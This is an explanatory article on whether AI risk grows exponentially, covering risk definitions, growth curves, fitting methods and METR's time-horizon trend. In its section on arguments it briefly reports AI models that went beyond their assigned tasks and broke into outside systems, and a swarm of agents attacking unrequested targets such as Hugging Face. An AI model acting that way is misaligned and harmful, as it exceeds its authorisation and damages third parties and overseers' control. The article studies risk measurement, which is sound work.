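# Do the risks from AI grow exponentially? How to tell exponential harm from linear or bounded harm

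## What would it mean for AI risk to grow exponentially?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have become much more capable since the early 2020s, and many of the people who build them warn that the dangers are growing too. Some describe this growth as exponential, which means that a quantity keeps doubling at regular intervals. Savings at a fixed interest rate grow this way, as do bacteria in a fresh dish until they run out of food. Whether danger from AI grows this way matters in practice. If a harm doubles every year, a government that takes three years to pass a law will face eight times the harm that prompted it. If the harm rises by the same modest amount each year, the government may still be able to pass the law in time.

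Nobody can test the claim that AI risk grows exponentially without specifying what "risk" means. It may refer to what AI systems can do, how widely people use them, how much harm people report, or how much harm occurs, and each of these can follow a different curve.

### Harm, risk, exposure and hazard

Harm is damage that has occurred, counted in victims, money, injuries or events over a stated period, such as the dollars people lost to one kind of fraud last year. Risk is the probability of a possible future harm combined with its severity. A 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $1 million and a 1-in-10 chance of losing $10,000 both carry an expected loss of $1,000, although most people would not feel the same about them.

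Exposure is the number of opportunities for a harm to occur, such as users, conversations or miles driven. Harm per exposure, which is total harm divided by exposure, shows whether each use is becoming more or less dangerous. If people hold twice as many conversations with AI systems this year as last, and each is half as dangerous, total harm has not changed. Reporting propensity is the share of harms that somebody notices and records. A count of reported harms can rise because harm rises or because people have started to look for it.

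Researchers cannot measure the risk of an event that can happen only once, such as a permanent loss of human control over AI, by counting occurrences. They instead use the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper that models this kind of catastrophe, gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month. This adds up to 0.12 over a year, so the probability of catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent.

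### Four shapes of growth

In the formulas below, x₀ is the starting level and t is the time in years.

- Linear growth adds a constant amount a each year: x(t) = x₀ + at. The percentage growth rate falls as the level rises.
- Exponential growth adds a constant percentage each year, so the doubling time d stays fixed: x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/d).
- Superexponential growth has a doubling time that shrinks. Many formulas behave like this, and a simple one is x(t) = x₀ · 2^(bt + ct²), with b and c both positive.
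- A logistic curve starts almost exponentially and levels off at a ceiling K: x(t) = K / (1 + (K/x₀ − 1) · e^(−rt)), where r sets the early growth rate. It stops steepening at its inflection point, which lies at half the ceiling.

The table shows one example of each. All four start at 10 and reach 20 after a year.

| Year | Linear (adds 10 a year) | Exponential (doubles every year) | Superexponential (b = 0.9, c = 0.1) | Logistic (ceiling of 200) |
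|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 30 | 40 | 46 | 38 |
| 3 | 40 | 80 | 121 | 66 |
| 4 | 50 | 160 | 368 | 102 |
| 5 | 60 | 320 | 1,280 | 138 |
| 6 | 70 | 640 | 5,120 | 165 |

In year two, the exponential curve is at 40 and the logistic curve is at 38, a gap that a modest measurement error would hide. By year six, the exponential curve is almost four times as high as the logistic curve.

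Everyday usage is looser than these definitions. Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* explains "exponential" to mean that a number "keeps going up faster". That is true of exponential growth, but also of many other kinds of growth. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 rise by a bigger step each time, while their percentage growth falls from 300 percent to 56 percent. Exponential growth can also be slow. A harm that grows by 2 percent a year is growing exponentially, and takes 35 years to double.

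### Four things the claim can mean

With these terms in place, "AI risk grows exponentially" has at least four readings:

1. Capability doubles at fixed intervals. AI systems can do more, including more dangerous things.
2. Use doubles at fixed intervals. Exposure grows, whatever happens to the danger of each use.
3. Yearly harm doubles at fixed intervals. Twice as many people lose money, or twice as much money, as in the period before.
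4. The hazard rate of a catastrophe doubles at fixed intervals. Each year that passes safely leads into a year twice as dangerous.

Someone can accept any one of these and reject the rest. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an improved model does not automatically gain broader permissions or more influence in the world. The paper defines a gap between what AI can do and what people can control, and warns against reading that gap as a probability of catastrophe. The gap may stay within a safe margin for some time as it widens, or it may already be too wide even if it is constant.

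Models of the hazard rate make the same separation. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the hazard depends on the level of capability, how fast capability is advancing, and how much safety knowledge researchers have built up. If developers pause, the hazard from rapid change stops, and the hazard from the existing level shrinks as safety knowledge accumulates. The paper's baseline assumes that under full-speed development, three quarters of the total hazard falls in the last three months, so the hazard rises steeply near the end. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* acknowledges that nobody has measured how much hazard a given amount of safety research removes.

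A probability cannot grow exponentially forever, because it cannot exceed 1. A 1 percent chance that doubles every year reaches 64 percent after six years, and the next doubling would take it to 128 percent. The hazard rate has no such limit, because it is a rate per unit of time. If it starts at 0.01 a year and doubles annually, the probability that the catastrophe has happened by the end of each year is 1, 3, 7, 14, 27, 47, 72, then 92 percent. That probability more than doubles each year at first, then flattens as it nears certainty. So the claim that the chance of catastrophe is growing exponentially can only be true of the hazard rate or the early part of the probability curve. Severity also has a limit, at least if it is measured in deaths, because a catastrophe cannot kill more people than are alive.

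### Who makes the claim

People rarely say outright that AI risk itself grows exponentially. AI lab leaders and safety researchers mostly use "exponential" to describe capability, and are less definite about danger.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, comes closest to saying that AI risk grows exponentially. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* applies the term to "general cognitive capabilities", which scaling laws (observed regularities that link computing power to performance) predict will keep rising exponentially. He adds that governments must deal with risks and opportunities that will "compound surprisingly quickly from here". Compounding is how exponential growth works, but Amodei gives no rate and does not say which quantity compounds.

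In a later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought this might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that "the scale of damage would ..." if AI grew more powerful without adequate guardrails. Linear growth in damage would fit this forecast as well as exponential growth would.

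Other warnings have the same form. Anthropic says that "as models become increasingly capable, their risks will increase", unless developers and society's defenders act (quoted in Veiga, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution" over the pace of development (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI*, 2026). The 2026 International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes accelerating capabilities, growing risks and mitigation that is falling behind (Transformer's interview with Bengio, *Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). ControlAI, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligent AI, goes a little further in *What is AI Extinction Risk?*, stating that as systems grow more capable "the danger scales with them". ControlAI does not say there whether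 "scales with" means "rises in proportion to", but if it does, danger grows exponentially whenever capability does.

*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), an essay by a safety researcher, describes AI capabilities as improving exponentially. It also describes models as becoming better aligned, meaning that they follow their developers' intentions more closely. The researcher worries that alignment is not improving fast enough to match the higher stakes. The graphs are fake, as the title says, and illustrate the researcher's intuitions.

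An estimate of the chance of catastrophe over some period doesn't show how fast the risk is growing. Elon Musk gave a 10 to 20 percent chance of annihilation within five to ten years, in a March 2025 exchange recorded in ControlAI's *AI Industry Leaders*. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. A 10 percent chance over ten years fits a constant hazard of about 1 percent a year, but it fits equally well with a hazard that starts near 0.01 percent and doubles annually to about 5 percent in the tenth year. Someone who believes the hazard is constant should expect next year to be as dangerous as this one, rather than twice as dangerous, yet would answer the usual survey question the same way as someone who believes it is doubling.

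### The comparison with carbon dioxide

Jacob Steinhardt, who works on AI measurement at the research organisation Transluce, looked for an AI counterpart to the Keeling Curve in *Building Technology to Drive AI Governance* (2026). The Keeling Curve is the record of atmospheric carbon dioxide that scientists have kept since 1958, and it became a foundation of climate policy. His candidate was the time-horizon chart from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI system completes in 50% of its attempts. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts an AI agent's success from that duration (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). According to figures Steinhardt cited in early 2026, time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

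*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) summarises the proposal as a Keeling Curve "for AI risk". Steinhardt's essay is more careful and does not say that risk grows exponentially. Steinhardt asks for metrics that track "AI trajectories and approaching thresholds", and says that the right choice is less obvious than it was for the climate, where scientists understood how emissions cause warming.

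The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian add that carbon dioxide is a physical quantity that instruments measure, whereas a time horizon is a statistical estimate that depends on the software tasks METR chose. The climate case also shows that a danger need not grow the way its cause does. Each doubling of carbon dioxide adds roughly the same amount of warming, so an exponential rise in the gas would produce a roughly linear rise in temperature. For AI, nobody has established the corresponding relation between time horizons and harm.

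### The arguments for and against

Three arguments stand behind the claim. The most common starts from capability trends:

- AI capability grows exponentially.
- Danger rises in proportion to capability.
- So danger grows exponentially.

Most of the published evidence concerns the first premise, while most of the disagreement concerns the second.

Incidents differ in how much harm they do, which weakens another argument, that harm must be climbing if the number of recorded AI incidents climbs by a steady percentage each year. There are many cases to record. Veiga mentions hackers who used Anthropic's AI to attack about 30 companies and government agencies, and AI models that went beyond their assigned tasks and broke into outside systems. The event that alarmed Amodei most in 2026 was an attack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents on targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company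 Hugging Face. By Amodei's account it injured no one and did minimal economic damage, yet a database would count it as one incident, just as it would count a fraud that ruined a thousand people.

The remaining argument is that AI has begun to improve AI. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a sufficiently intelligent machine could design better machines, which would design better ones still. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research. A year later Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. If that continues, capability will grow superexponentially, and forecasts that assume a fixed doubling time will be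 too low. Acceleration can have other causes. Epoch AI's *have ai capabilities accelerated* tested several curves against data held back from the fitting and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures, but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer.

The main opposing view accepts much of this about capability but denies that harm must follow, because slow adoption, defences and institutions limit it. Its proponents argue that an AI system does damage mostly where people have connected it to something that matters, and that companies, hospitals and power grids change their procedures slowly. Critics add that growth in AI itself must eventually slow. Axios notes that Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, ran into physical limits, and suggests that electricity, finance or public disillusionment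 could similarly limit AI. Brookings points out that nothing in a finite system grows exponentially forever. That is correct, but it doesn't show when AI's growth will slow. The same commentary said in mid-2025 that AI progress seemed to be stalling, and the following year's models proved it wrong.

Some people who warn about AI risk also support the argument from defences. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on safeguards, testing and the willingness to hold a model back, and rejects the idea that AI development carries a fixed chance of disaster. Amodei adds that AI systems may be among the best tools against AI that others misuse or build carelessly, and that the risks can become very small with the right choices.

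The two camps differ most over institutions. Frazier (2026), in *The AI Future*, a commentary from the libertarian think tank the Cato Institute, expects disciplined, step-by-step governance to keep the AI age from both doom and delirium. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* calls society's lack of preparation the worst news of all and sees no sign that governments are catching up. Both could be right about different harms. Banks and police forces have long experience with fraud and can adjust as losses mount, but nobody gets a chance to adjust after a catastrophe that happens only once.

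## Why do an exponential and a levelling curve look alike at first?

A type of fraud that banks will soon contain can produce the same record in its first few years as one that will keep doubling for decades. Better data would only partly solve this problem, because the similarity follows from the formula for the logistic curve.

### Growth far below the ceiling

An exponential has a constant growth rate, r. The growth rate of a logistic curve with ceiling K depends on the level h that it has reached:

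growth rate = r(1 − h/K)

A logistic curve's proportional growth rate starts falling at once, but for a long time the drop is too small to notice. At 1 percent of the ceiling, the rate is 99 percent of r, the growth rate if there were no ceiling. At 10 percent it is 90 percent of r, and at the inflection point, halfway up, it is half of r.

The table shows a quantity that doubles every year at first. The logistic curves have a ceiling of 100 and start at 1 percent or 10 percent of it.

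| Year | Exponential from 1 | Logistic from 1 | Exponential from 10 | Logistic from 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.98 | 20 | 18 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.88 | 40 | 31 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.5 | 80 | 47 |
| 4 | 16 | 13.9 | 160 | 64 |
| 5 | 32 | 24.4 | 320 | 78 |

After three years, the logistic curve that started at 1 is 7 percent below the matching exponential, while the one that started at 10 is 41 percent below. In general, the shortfall reaches 10 percent once the exponential has risen by a ninth of the ceiling. Someone with only the data does not know the ceiling, so they cannot tell which pair of columns applies.

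Forecasters also don't know the true starting growth rate, and a slightly wrong rate can hide the slowdown. An exponential that grows by 93 percent a year, instead of 100, stays within about 4 percent of the "Logistic from 1" column from year 0 to year 4. By year 10, that exponential has reached 717 and the logistic curve has reached 91.

Other S-shaped curves show even fewer early signs of levelling off. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, describe a curve that grows exactly exponentially until it reaches half its ceiling, and only then slows. Even unlimited, perfect data from before that point would not show where the ceiling is. This can happen when the first people affected differ from the rest. For example, the early buyers of a new technology may behave quite differently from the majority who might follow them. Sandberg and colleagues also simulated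 two epidemics in which a tenth of the population differed from the rest in immunity and incubation period. The case counts matched for 18 days, then diverged widely.

### What the tests can show

The simplest test is to plot the data on a log scale, where equal distances stand for equal percentage changes. Exponential growth then forms a straight line, while linear growth forms a curve that flattens from the start. In *Is it growing exponentially fast?*, Chowell and Viboud (2016) look for a line that stays straight over several generations of a disease (a generation is the time from one infection to the infections it causes). Such a line is good evidence against linear growth but weak evidence against a ceiling, because the values in the "Logistic from 1" column would also look straight on this plot for three or four years.

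A bend in the curve doesn't prove that a ceiling is near, either. In the COVID-19 model that Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) present in *Predictability*, a lockdown bends the curve whether it ends the epidemic or leaves it growing exponentially at a slower rate.

Plotting the growth rate against the level distinguishes more types of growth. Exponential growth gives a flat line, and superexponential growth gives a rising one. Logistic growth gives a straight line that falls to zero at the ceiling, K, so a forecaster can estimate K by extending the line. If the level, h, grows linearly by a per year, the growth rate is a/h, which halves whenever the level doubles.

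This plot is sensitive to noise because each growth rate is calculated from the difference between two measurements. If a quantity doubles every year and each measurement is typically off by 5 percent, the estimated growth rate is off by about 10 percent. A logistic curve at a tenth of its ceiling has slowed by the same amount, so noise can hide the slowdown. Averaging over many measurements helps, but an annual series of harms may have only five or six.

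Real growth often falls somewhere between linear and exponential. Viboud, Simonsen and Chowell (2015), in *A generalized-growth model to characterize the early ascending phase*, place it on that range with a single extra parameter, p:

dC/dt = rC^p

C is the cumulative number of cases, and dC/dt is the number of new cases per unit of time. If p = 1, growth is exponential. If p = 0, new cases arrive at a constant rate and the cumulative total rises linearly. If p = 0.5, the rate of new cases rises linearly and the total rises roughly with the square of time. So if yearly harm is growing linearly, p should be near 0.5, not near 0.

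Viboud and colleagues applied the model to about 20 outbreaks and found an average p of 0.61. The 1918 influenza pandemic in San Francisco had a p of 0.98, which is close to exponential. HIV/AIDS in Japan had a p of about 0.5, and one Ebola outbreak in Liberia had a p of 0.14. The estimates were often imprecise. For Ebola in Guéckédou, Guinea, p was 0.71 with a 95 percent interval from 0.31 to 1.0, which includes both exponential growth and growth in which new cases rise more and more slowly.

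Small differences in p greatly change the forecast. Chowell and Viboud simulated outbreaks with p = 0.96, r = 0.4 a day and one initial case. For p below 1, the equation's solution is C(t) = (r(1 − p)t + C₀^(1−p))^(1/(1−p)), which gives about 217 cases by day 15 with these values. An exponential through the first case and the day-15 total would reach about 47,000 cases by day 30, while the equation gives about 18,000. Exponential forecasts also went wrong within a few generations in Chowell and Viboud's simulations. The model has no ceiling, so a p below 1 shows that growth is slower than exponential but not that it will stop. Viboud and colleagues also capped p at 1, which rules out superexponential growth from the start.

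A further difficulty is that a formula with more parameters can nearly always fit past data more closely, whether or not it is right. An exponential has two parameters and a logistic curve has three. Statisticians therefore charge a penalty for each extra one. A common version, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), prefers the formula with the lowest value of

n · ln(S/n) + k · ln(n)

where n is the number of data points, k the number of parameters and S the sum of squared errors. With 12 data points, the logistic curve must cut the squared error by about 19 percent to justify its third parameter. With 50 points, it needs a cut of about 8 percent.

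METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) makes a similar argument informally. It had data from only 12 frontier models, and a two-parameter exponential fitted them well, so METR judged that curves with more parameters would probably overfit, or fit noise in the data. That is a sound reason to describe the past with an exponential but a poor reason to expect no ceiling, because a distant ceiling would hardly have affected the data yet, and adding a third parameter to represent it would barely improve the fit. METR accepts this, and says that without any sign of levelling it is "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau".

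Out-of-sample tests measure how well a formula predicts data it was not fitted to. Epoch AI's study of AI capability trends fitted eight formulas to the early part of each series, predicted the later points, then added one observation and repeated the process. Before comparing the results, it chose the error over the following six months as its main measure. It also checked whether dropping any single observation would change the ranking. On individual measures, several formulas did about equally well.

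A formula is less likely to pass this test by luck than to fit the data well by luck, but the test has two limits. It can only score forecasts for periods that have already happened, so it can't favour a curve for correctly predicting that growth will level off next year. It also ranks only the formulas that someone chose to include. Epoch AI wanted to know whether progress had sped up, and none of the eight formulas it compared has a ceiling.

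### How far off fitted ceilings are

Even when an S-curve is the right choice, its ceiling is hard to estimate. *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Debecker and Modis, 1994) fitted some 35,000 S-curves to simulated data and found that if the data cover at least half of the curve, and each point is accurate to within 10 percent, the error in the estimated ceiling will be below 20 percent with 90 percent confidence. *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) gives the same rule with 95 percent confidence, so the exact confidence level shouldn't be relied on heavily.

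More importantly, the rule's condition means that it helps only forecasters whose data already reach the inflection point. Before then, as Sandberg and colleagues explain, forecasters can learn a lot from the data about the growth rate but very little about the ceiling. After the inflection point, the reverse is true.

Fitting programs also tend to put the ceiling too low, according to Modis, who has fitted between 15,000 and 20,000 curves to real data. Modis tried to correct for this bias when forecasting the number of American Nobel laureates, but the forecast was still 18 percent too low ten years later.

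Market researchers have the same trouble with new products. *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* found, across twelve innovations, that whenever the observed number of adopters rose by 10 percent, the estimated ceiling on the market rose by about 5 percent. The estimates drifted upward in the same way in simulated data, even though the researchers knew they had the right formula. In those simulations, the estimated ceiling could be 20 percent too low. When the researchers tried more flexible formulas on six of the innovations, the drift got worse.

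Sandberg and colleagues found that early estimates of the ceiling tend towards twice the current level, which is what a logistic fit produces if it places the inflection point near the present. They suggest treating such an estimate as a lower bound in most cases. The mistake can persist for a long time, as it did in forecasts of "peak oil". In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Others kept predicting an imminent peak for decades afterwards, while production went on rising.

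The predicted ceiling also depends on which S-curve is used. *Rational evaluation of various epidemic models based on the COVID-19 data* (2020) reports that the logistic curve underestimated the size of outbreaks in China, while the Gompertz curve, another S-shape, overestimated it. A logistic curve stops steepening at 50 percent of its ceiling, and a Gompertz curve at about 37 percent. If growth stops steepening today, a logistic curve therefore implies a ceiling of 2 times the current level, and a Gompertz curve about 2.7 times. The same study found no way to rank the models early in an epidemic.

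The forecast also depends on whether the forecaster fits a curve to yearly figures or to a running total. Modis fitted S-curves to Microsoft's quarterly revenue and to its cumulative revenue, and got very different forecasts. When quarterly revenue levels off, the company keeps bringing in the same amount each quarter, but cumulative revenue levels off only if quarterly revenue falls towards zero. An analyst of AI harm faces the same choice, since a cumulative count of victims keeps rising even when there are fewer new victims each year.

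Castro and colleagues concluded that nobody can forecast the turning point of an epidemic while it is still spreading. They fitted their lockdown model to Spain's COVID-19 cases up to 29 March 2020, and its 95 percent range ran from an epidemic that flattened to one that kept growing exponentially. The model gave a 26 percent chance that the lockdown would produce a peak, and the peak came around 18 April. This hardly refutes the model, since outcomes with a 26 percent chance happen often and Spain tightened its restrictions on 30 March, the day after the data ended. But a government that took the forecast to mean there would be no peak would have been misled.

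Better records would not have removed the uncertainty. Castro and colleagues repeated the exercise with noise-free data generated from their own equations, using settings under which the lockdown fails. The possible paths still diverged widely, and the fit gave a 3 percent chance that the lockdown had succeeded.

Epidemics are hard to forecast because the outcome depends on whether each infected person infects, on average, more or fewer than one other. Growth of 1 percent a day and decline of 1 percent a day look much the same over a week, but over 60 days the first raises cases by 82 percent and the second cuts them by 45 percent. A fraud that spreads about as fast as banks can block it would be just as hard to forecast.

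Turning points are easier to recognise afterwards. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* shows that a model could have detected the three turning points of the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto 10, 5 and 7 days after they occurred. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* finds that estimates of the final size of the Zika outbreak in Brazil stabilised once the data ran slightly past the turning point. If agencies count a harm once a year and need a similar number of data points to recognise its turning point, the delay will last years.

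Knowing the ceiling from other evidence helps more than using a better method to fit the curve. For example, a disease cannot infect more people than a country contains, and a fraud cannot take more money than its victims can get hold of. But such limits may be too distant to help predict the next five years.

### Staggered S-curves

A long exponential can consist entirely of short S-curves. Suppose that ten waves of some activity follow one another a year apart. Each wave is logistic, and climbs from 12 to 88 percent of its ceiling within two years. The first wave has a ceiling of 2, the second a ceiling of 4, and so on up to 1,024 for the tenth. Their total develops like this:

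| Year | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 26 | 55 | 111 | 224 | 445 | 855 | 1,468 | 1,914 | 2,026 |

From year four to year eight, the total doubles almost exactly every year, even though several of the waves have already levelled off. This growth continues only while new, larger waves keep arriving. When they stop, the total flattens within about three years. No one could have told from the first eight years' figures how many waves were left.

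The Ebola epidemic in West Africa grew partly in this way. Chowell, Viboud and colleagues compared national case totals with those of individual districts during 2014 in *The Western Africa Ebola Virus Disease Epidemic* (2015). The national totals grew roughly exponentially at times, but most district totals grew more slowly, and a quadratic curve often fitted them better. In each of the three worst-affected countries, the virus reached a new district every 10 to 13 days on average, which helped keep the national total climbing. Forecasts that assumed exponential growth greatly overestimated the final size of the epidemic.

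Splitting a total into its parts can therefore show that its growth only looks exponential, if figures for the parts are available in time. *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa* notes that the district figures became public only in November 2014, after the main surge had passed. Chowell and colleagues advise against using an exponential to forecast such an epidemic more than one or two months ahead. Total losses to AI-assisted fraud could also look exponential if each new kind of scam spreads quickly and then levels off while another takes its place.

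Waves can also multiply each other's effects. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) suggests that this happens in AI, with the underlying language model following one S-curve and its training in step-by-step reasoning following another. The paper proves a theorem about the product of k logistic curves of equal height with evenly spaced inflection points. The product grows exponentially before the first inflection point and levels off after the last. In between, its growth rate falls each time another curve flattens. The product therefore resembles an exponential less closely than the ten waves above do. A long enough series would show a steady bend on a log scale, though a short or noisy one might not.

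Past waves are some evidence that more will come. If a field has produced a breakthrough every two years for a decade, it would be odd to assume that the latest is the last. But the evidence for the next wave comes from knowledge of the field, such as what researchers are working on and what it costs, and curve fitting cannot replace that knowledge.

### Raw scale or log scale

Two analysts can fit curves to the same numbers and disagree because they measured errors differently. A standard fit minimises the sum of the squared errors. On a raw scale, errors are absolute amounts, so the largest values, which are the latest ones in a growing series, influence the fit most. On a log scale, errors are in effect percentages, so a small early value counts as much as a large late one.

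Suppose an exponential predicts 1 for the first year and 512 for the tenth, but the actual figures are 1.5 and 450. On the raw scale, the squared error is about 15,000 times as large in the tenth year as in the first, so a curve fitted on that scale will bend towards the lower tenth-year figure and may level off at a ceiling. On the log scale, the squared error is about ten times as large in the first year as in the tenth, so the tenth-year shortfall has much less effect on the fit.

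This difference contributes to a dispute about AI capability. METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of time horizons, while Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the raw values and found that the inflection point had already passed. They acknowledge that it is unfair to compare the two fits by their errors, because each method minimises a different kind of error.

A log scale is better when measurements are typically off by a fixed percentage, because it treats those errors evenly, while a raw scale is better when they are off by a fixed amount. Castro and colleagues fitted their epidemic data on a log scale because a raw scale would have given too much weight to later dates.

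Counts of independent events fall between the two, since their random scatter is roughly the square root of the count. A year with 10,000 incidents will vary by about 100, or 1 percent, while a year with 4 incidents will vary by about 2, or 50 percent. A log-scale fit gives both years the same weight, so a few chance events at the start of a series can distort the fitted trend. A raw-scale fit gives too much weight to the years with large counts. Statisticians usually handle such data with a Poisson model, which weights each count according to the scatter expected at its size.

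## Are AI capabilities growing exponentially?

By the best-known measure, METR's time horizon estimates, AI capabilities have grown at least exponentially since 2019, and growth sped up around 2024. But these estimates come mostly from software tasks, and other curves also fit them. New evidence also suggests that AI has begun to speed up AI research, which could make growth superexponential.

### How METR measures a time horizon

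METR first times software engineers as they attempt each task, such as writing a function or training a classifier, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If it has no usable times for a task, an expert estimates one. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29 percent of the 228 tasks in METR's early 2026 suite relied on such estimates. AI models then attempt each task, usually eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, regardless of how long the AI took.

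For each AI model, METR fits a curve that links the length of a task to the chance of success. The formula simplifies to:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the AI model completes a task that takes a human time t. The fit gives each model a time horizon, h, and a number, β, that sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is one hour and β is 1, the model completes 80 percent of 15-minute tasks, 50 percent of one-hour tasks and 20 percent of four-hour tasks.

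METR then plots the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR estimates the horizons without using release dates, so the method does not build in exponential growth.

### From seven months to 3.6

In March 2025 METR estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number of tasks that take eight hours or longer. The estimated doubling time depends on the suite and on which AI models the line covers:

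| Models released | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with old estimates for models before 2023) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that METR's time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with verifiable answers.

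Headline estimates of the doubling time have fallen from seven months to four and then to 3.6, which suggests superexponential growth, but part of the fall comes from changes in the measurement. When METR switched to a new suite of tasks, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. Lowering the early figures and raising the later ones makes the growth trend steeper, even though the AI models are the same.

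The old suite gives cleaner evidence because it uses the same tasks for every period. The doubling time on those tasks falls from 196 days for the whole record to 109 days for models released since 2024, so growth did speed up. It is less clear that growth is still speeding up, because the November estimate of 110 days is longer than the 89 days METR calculated in January for models since 2024. However, the tasks had changed again by November, and the two estimates may cover different periods.

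Doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by 3.3 a year, and doubling every 3.6 months multiplies it by 10. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, already estimated the pace at about 10 times a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. It attributed the fast growth to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and predicted that the boost would fade once this training took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. METR's November estimate shows no slowdown, though a slowdown that began only a few months earlier might barely affect the estimate.

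### The trend is firmer than the horizons

In February 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Its test suite had few tasks that long, and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

The estimate also depends on how METR analyses the results. In a 2026 note, METR recalculated the Opus 4.6 horizon as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this assumed better performance than the model's real results. Occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50 percent at a longer task length. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the estimate to about 7 hours.

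These problems affect the doubling time much less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend allowing for uncertain human times and for people who failed the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the line on the log plot up or down but doesn't change its slope, which determines the doubling time.

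An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger engineers, and the public data isn't enough to rule this out. If so, the recorded times for those tasks would be shorter than an average engineer's, and METR would understate the longest horizons and the speed of growth.

### A curve that levelled off too soon

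In February 2026 Ge and colleagues argued that METR's data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Their curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, whereas METR had tried a logistic curve and placed the inflection point far in the future.

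They did not publish a ceiling, but we can estimate it because a logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point. On METR's old suite, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025, and xAI's Grok 4 had one of 109 minutes in July. A straight line between them gives about 103 minutes on 6 June, the inflection date, which implies a ceiling of about 206 minutes, or nearly three and a half hours.

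AI models soon passed that level. In January 2026 METR listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes on the old suite, which Ge and colleagues had also used, but the interval of 110 minutes to 21 hours was too wide to show whether the model had passed it. Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours on the new suite, with the lower end of its interval above five hours. By November public models had reached 27 hours.

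The change of tasks complicates this comparison but cannot explain a gap that large. When METR moved to the new suite in January, the horizons of the recent models it remeasured rose by 7 to 55 percent. Opus 4.6's horizon was about 250 percent above the ceiling, and the November figure was almost 700 percent above it. METR may have changed the tasks more in November than in January, but the November changes made them harder.

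Ge and colleagues also compared how closely several curves fitted the horizons:

| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single logistic curve | 27.4 |
| Two logistic curves, multiplied | 203.7 |
| METR's exponential | 339.9 |
| Two flexible curves (splines), multiplied | 511.8 |
| Two exponentials, multiplied | 2,874.7 |

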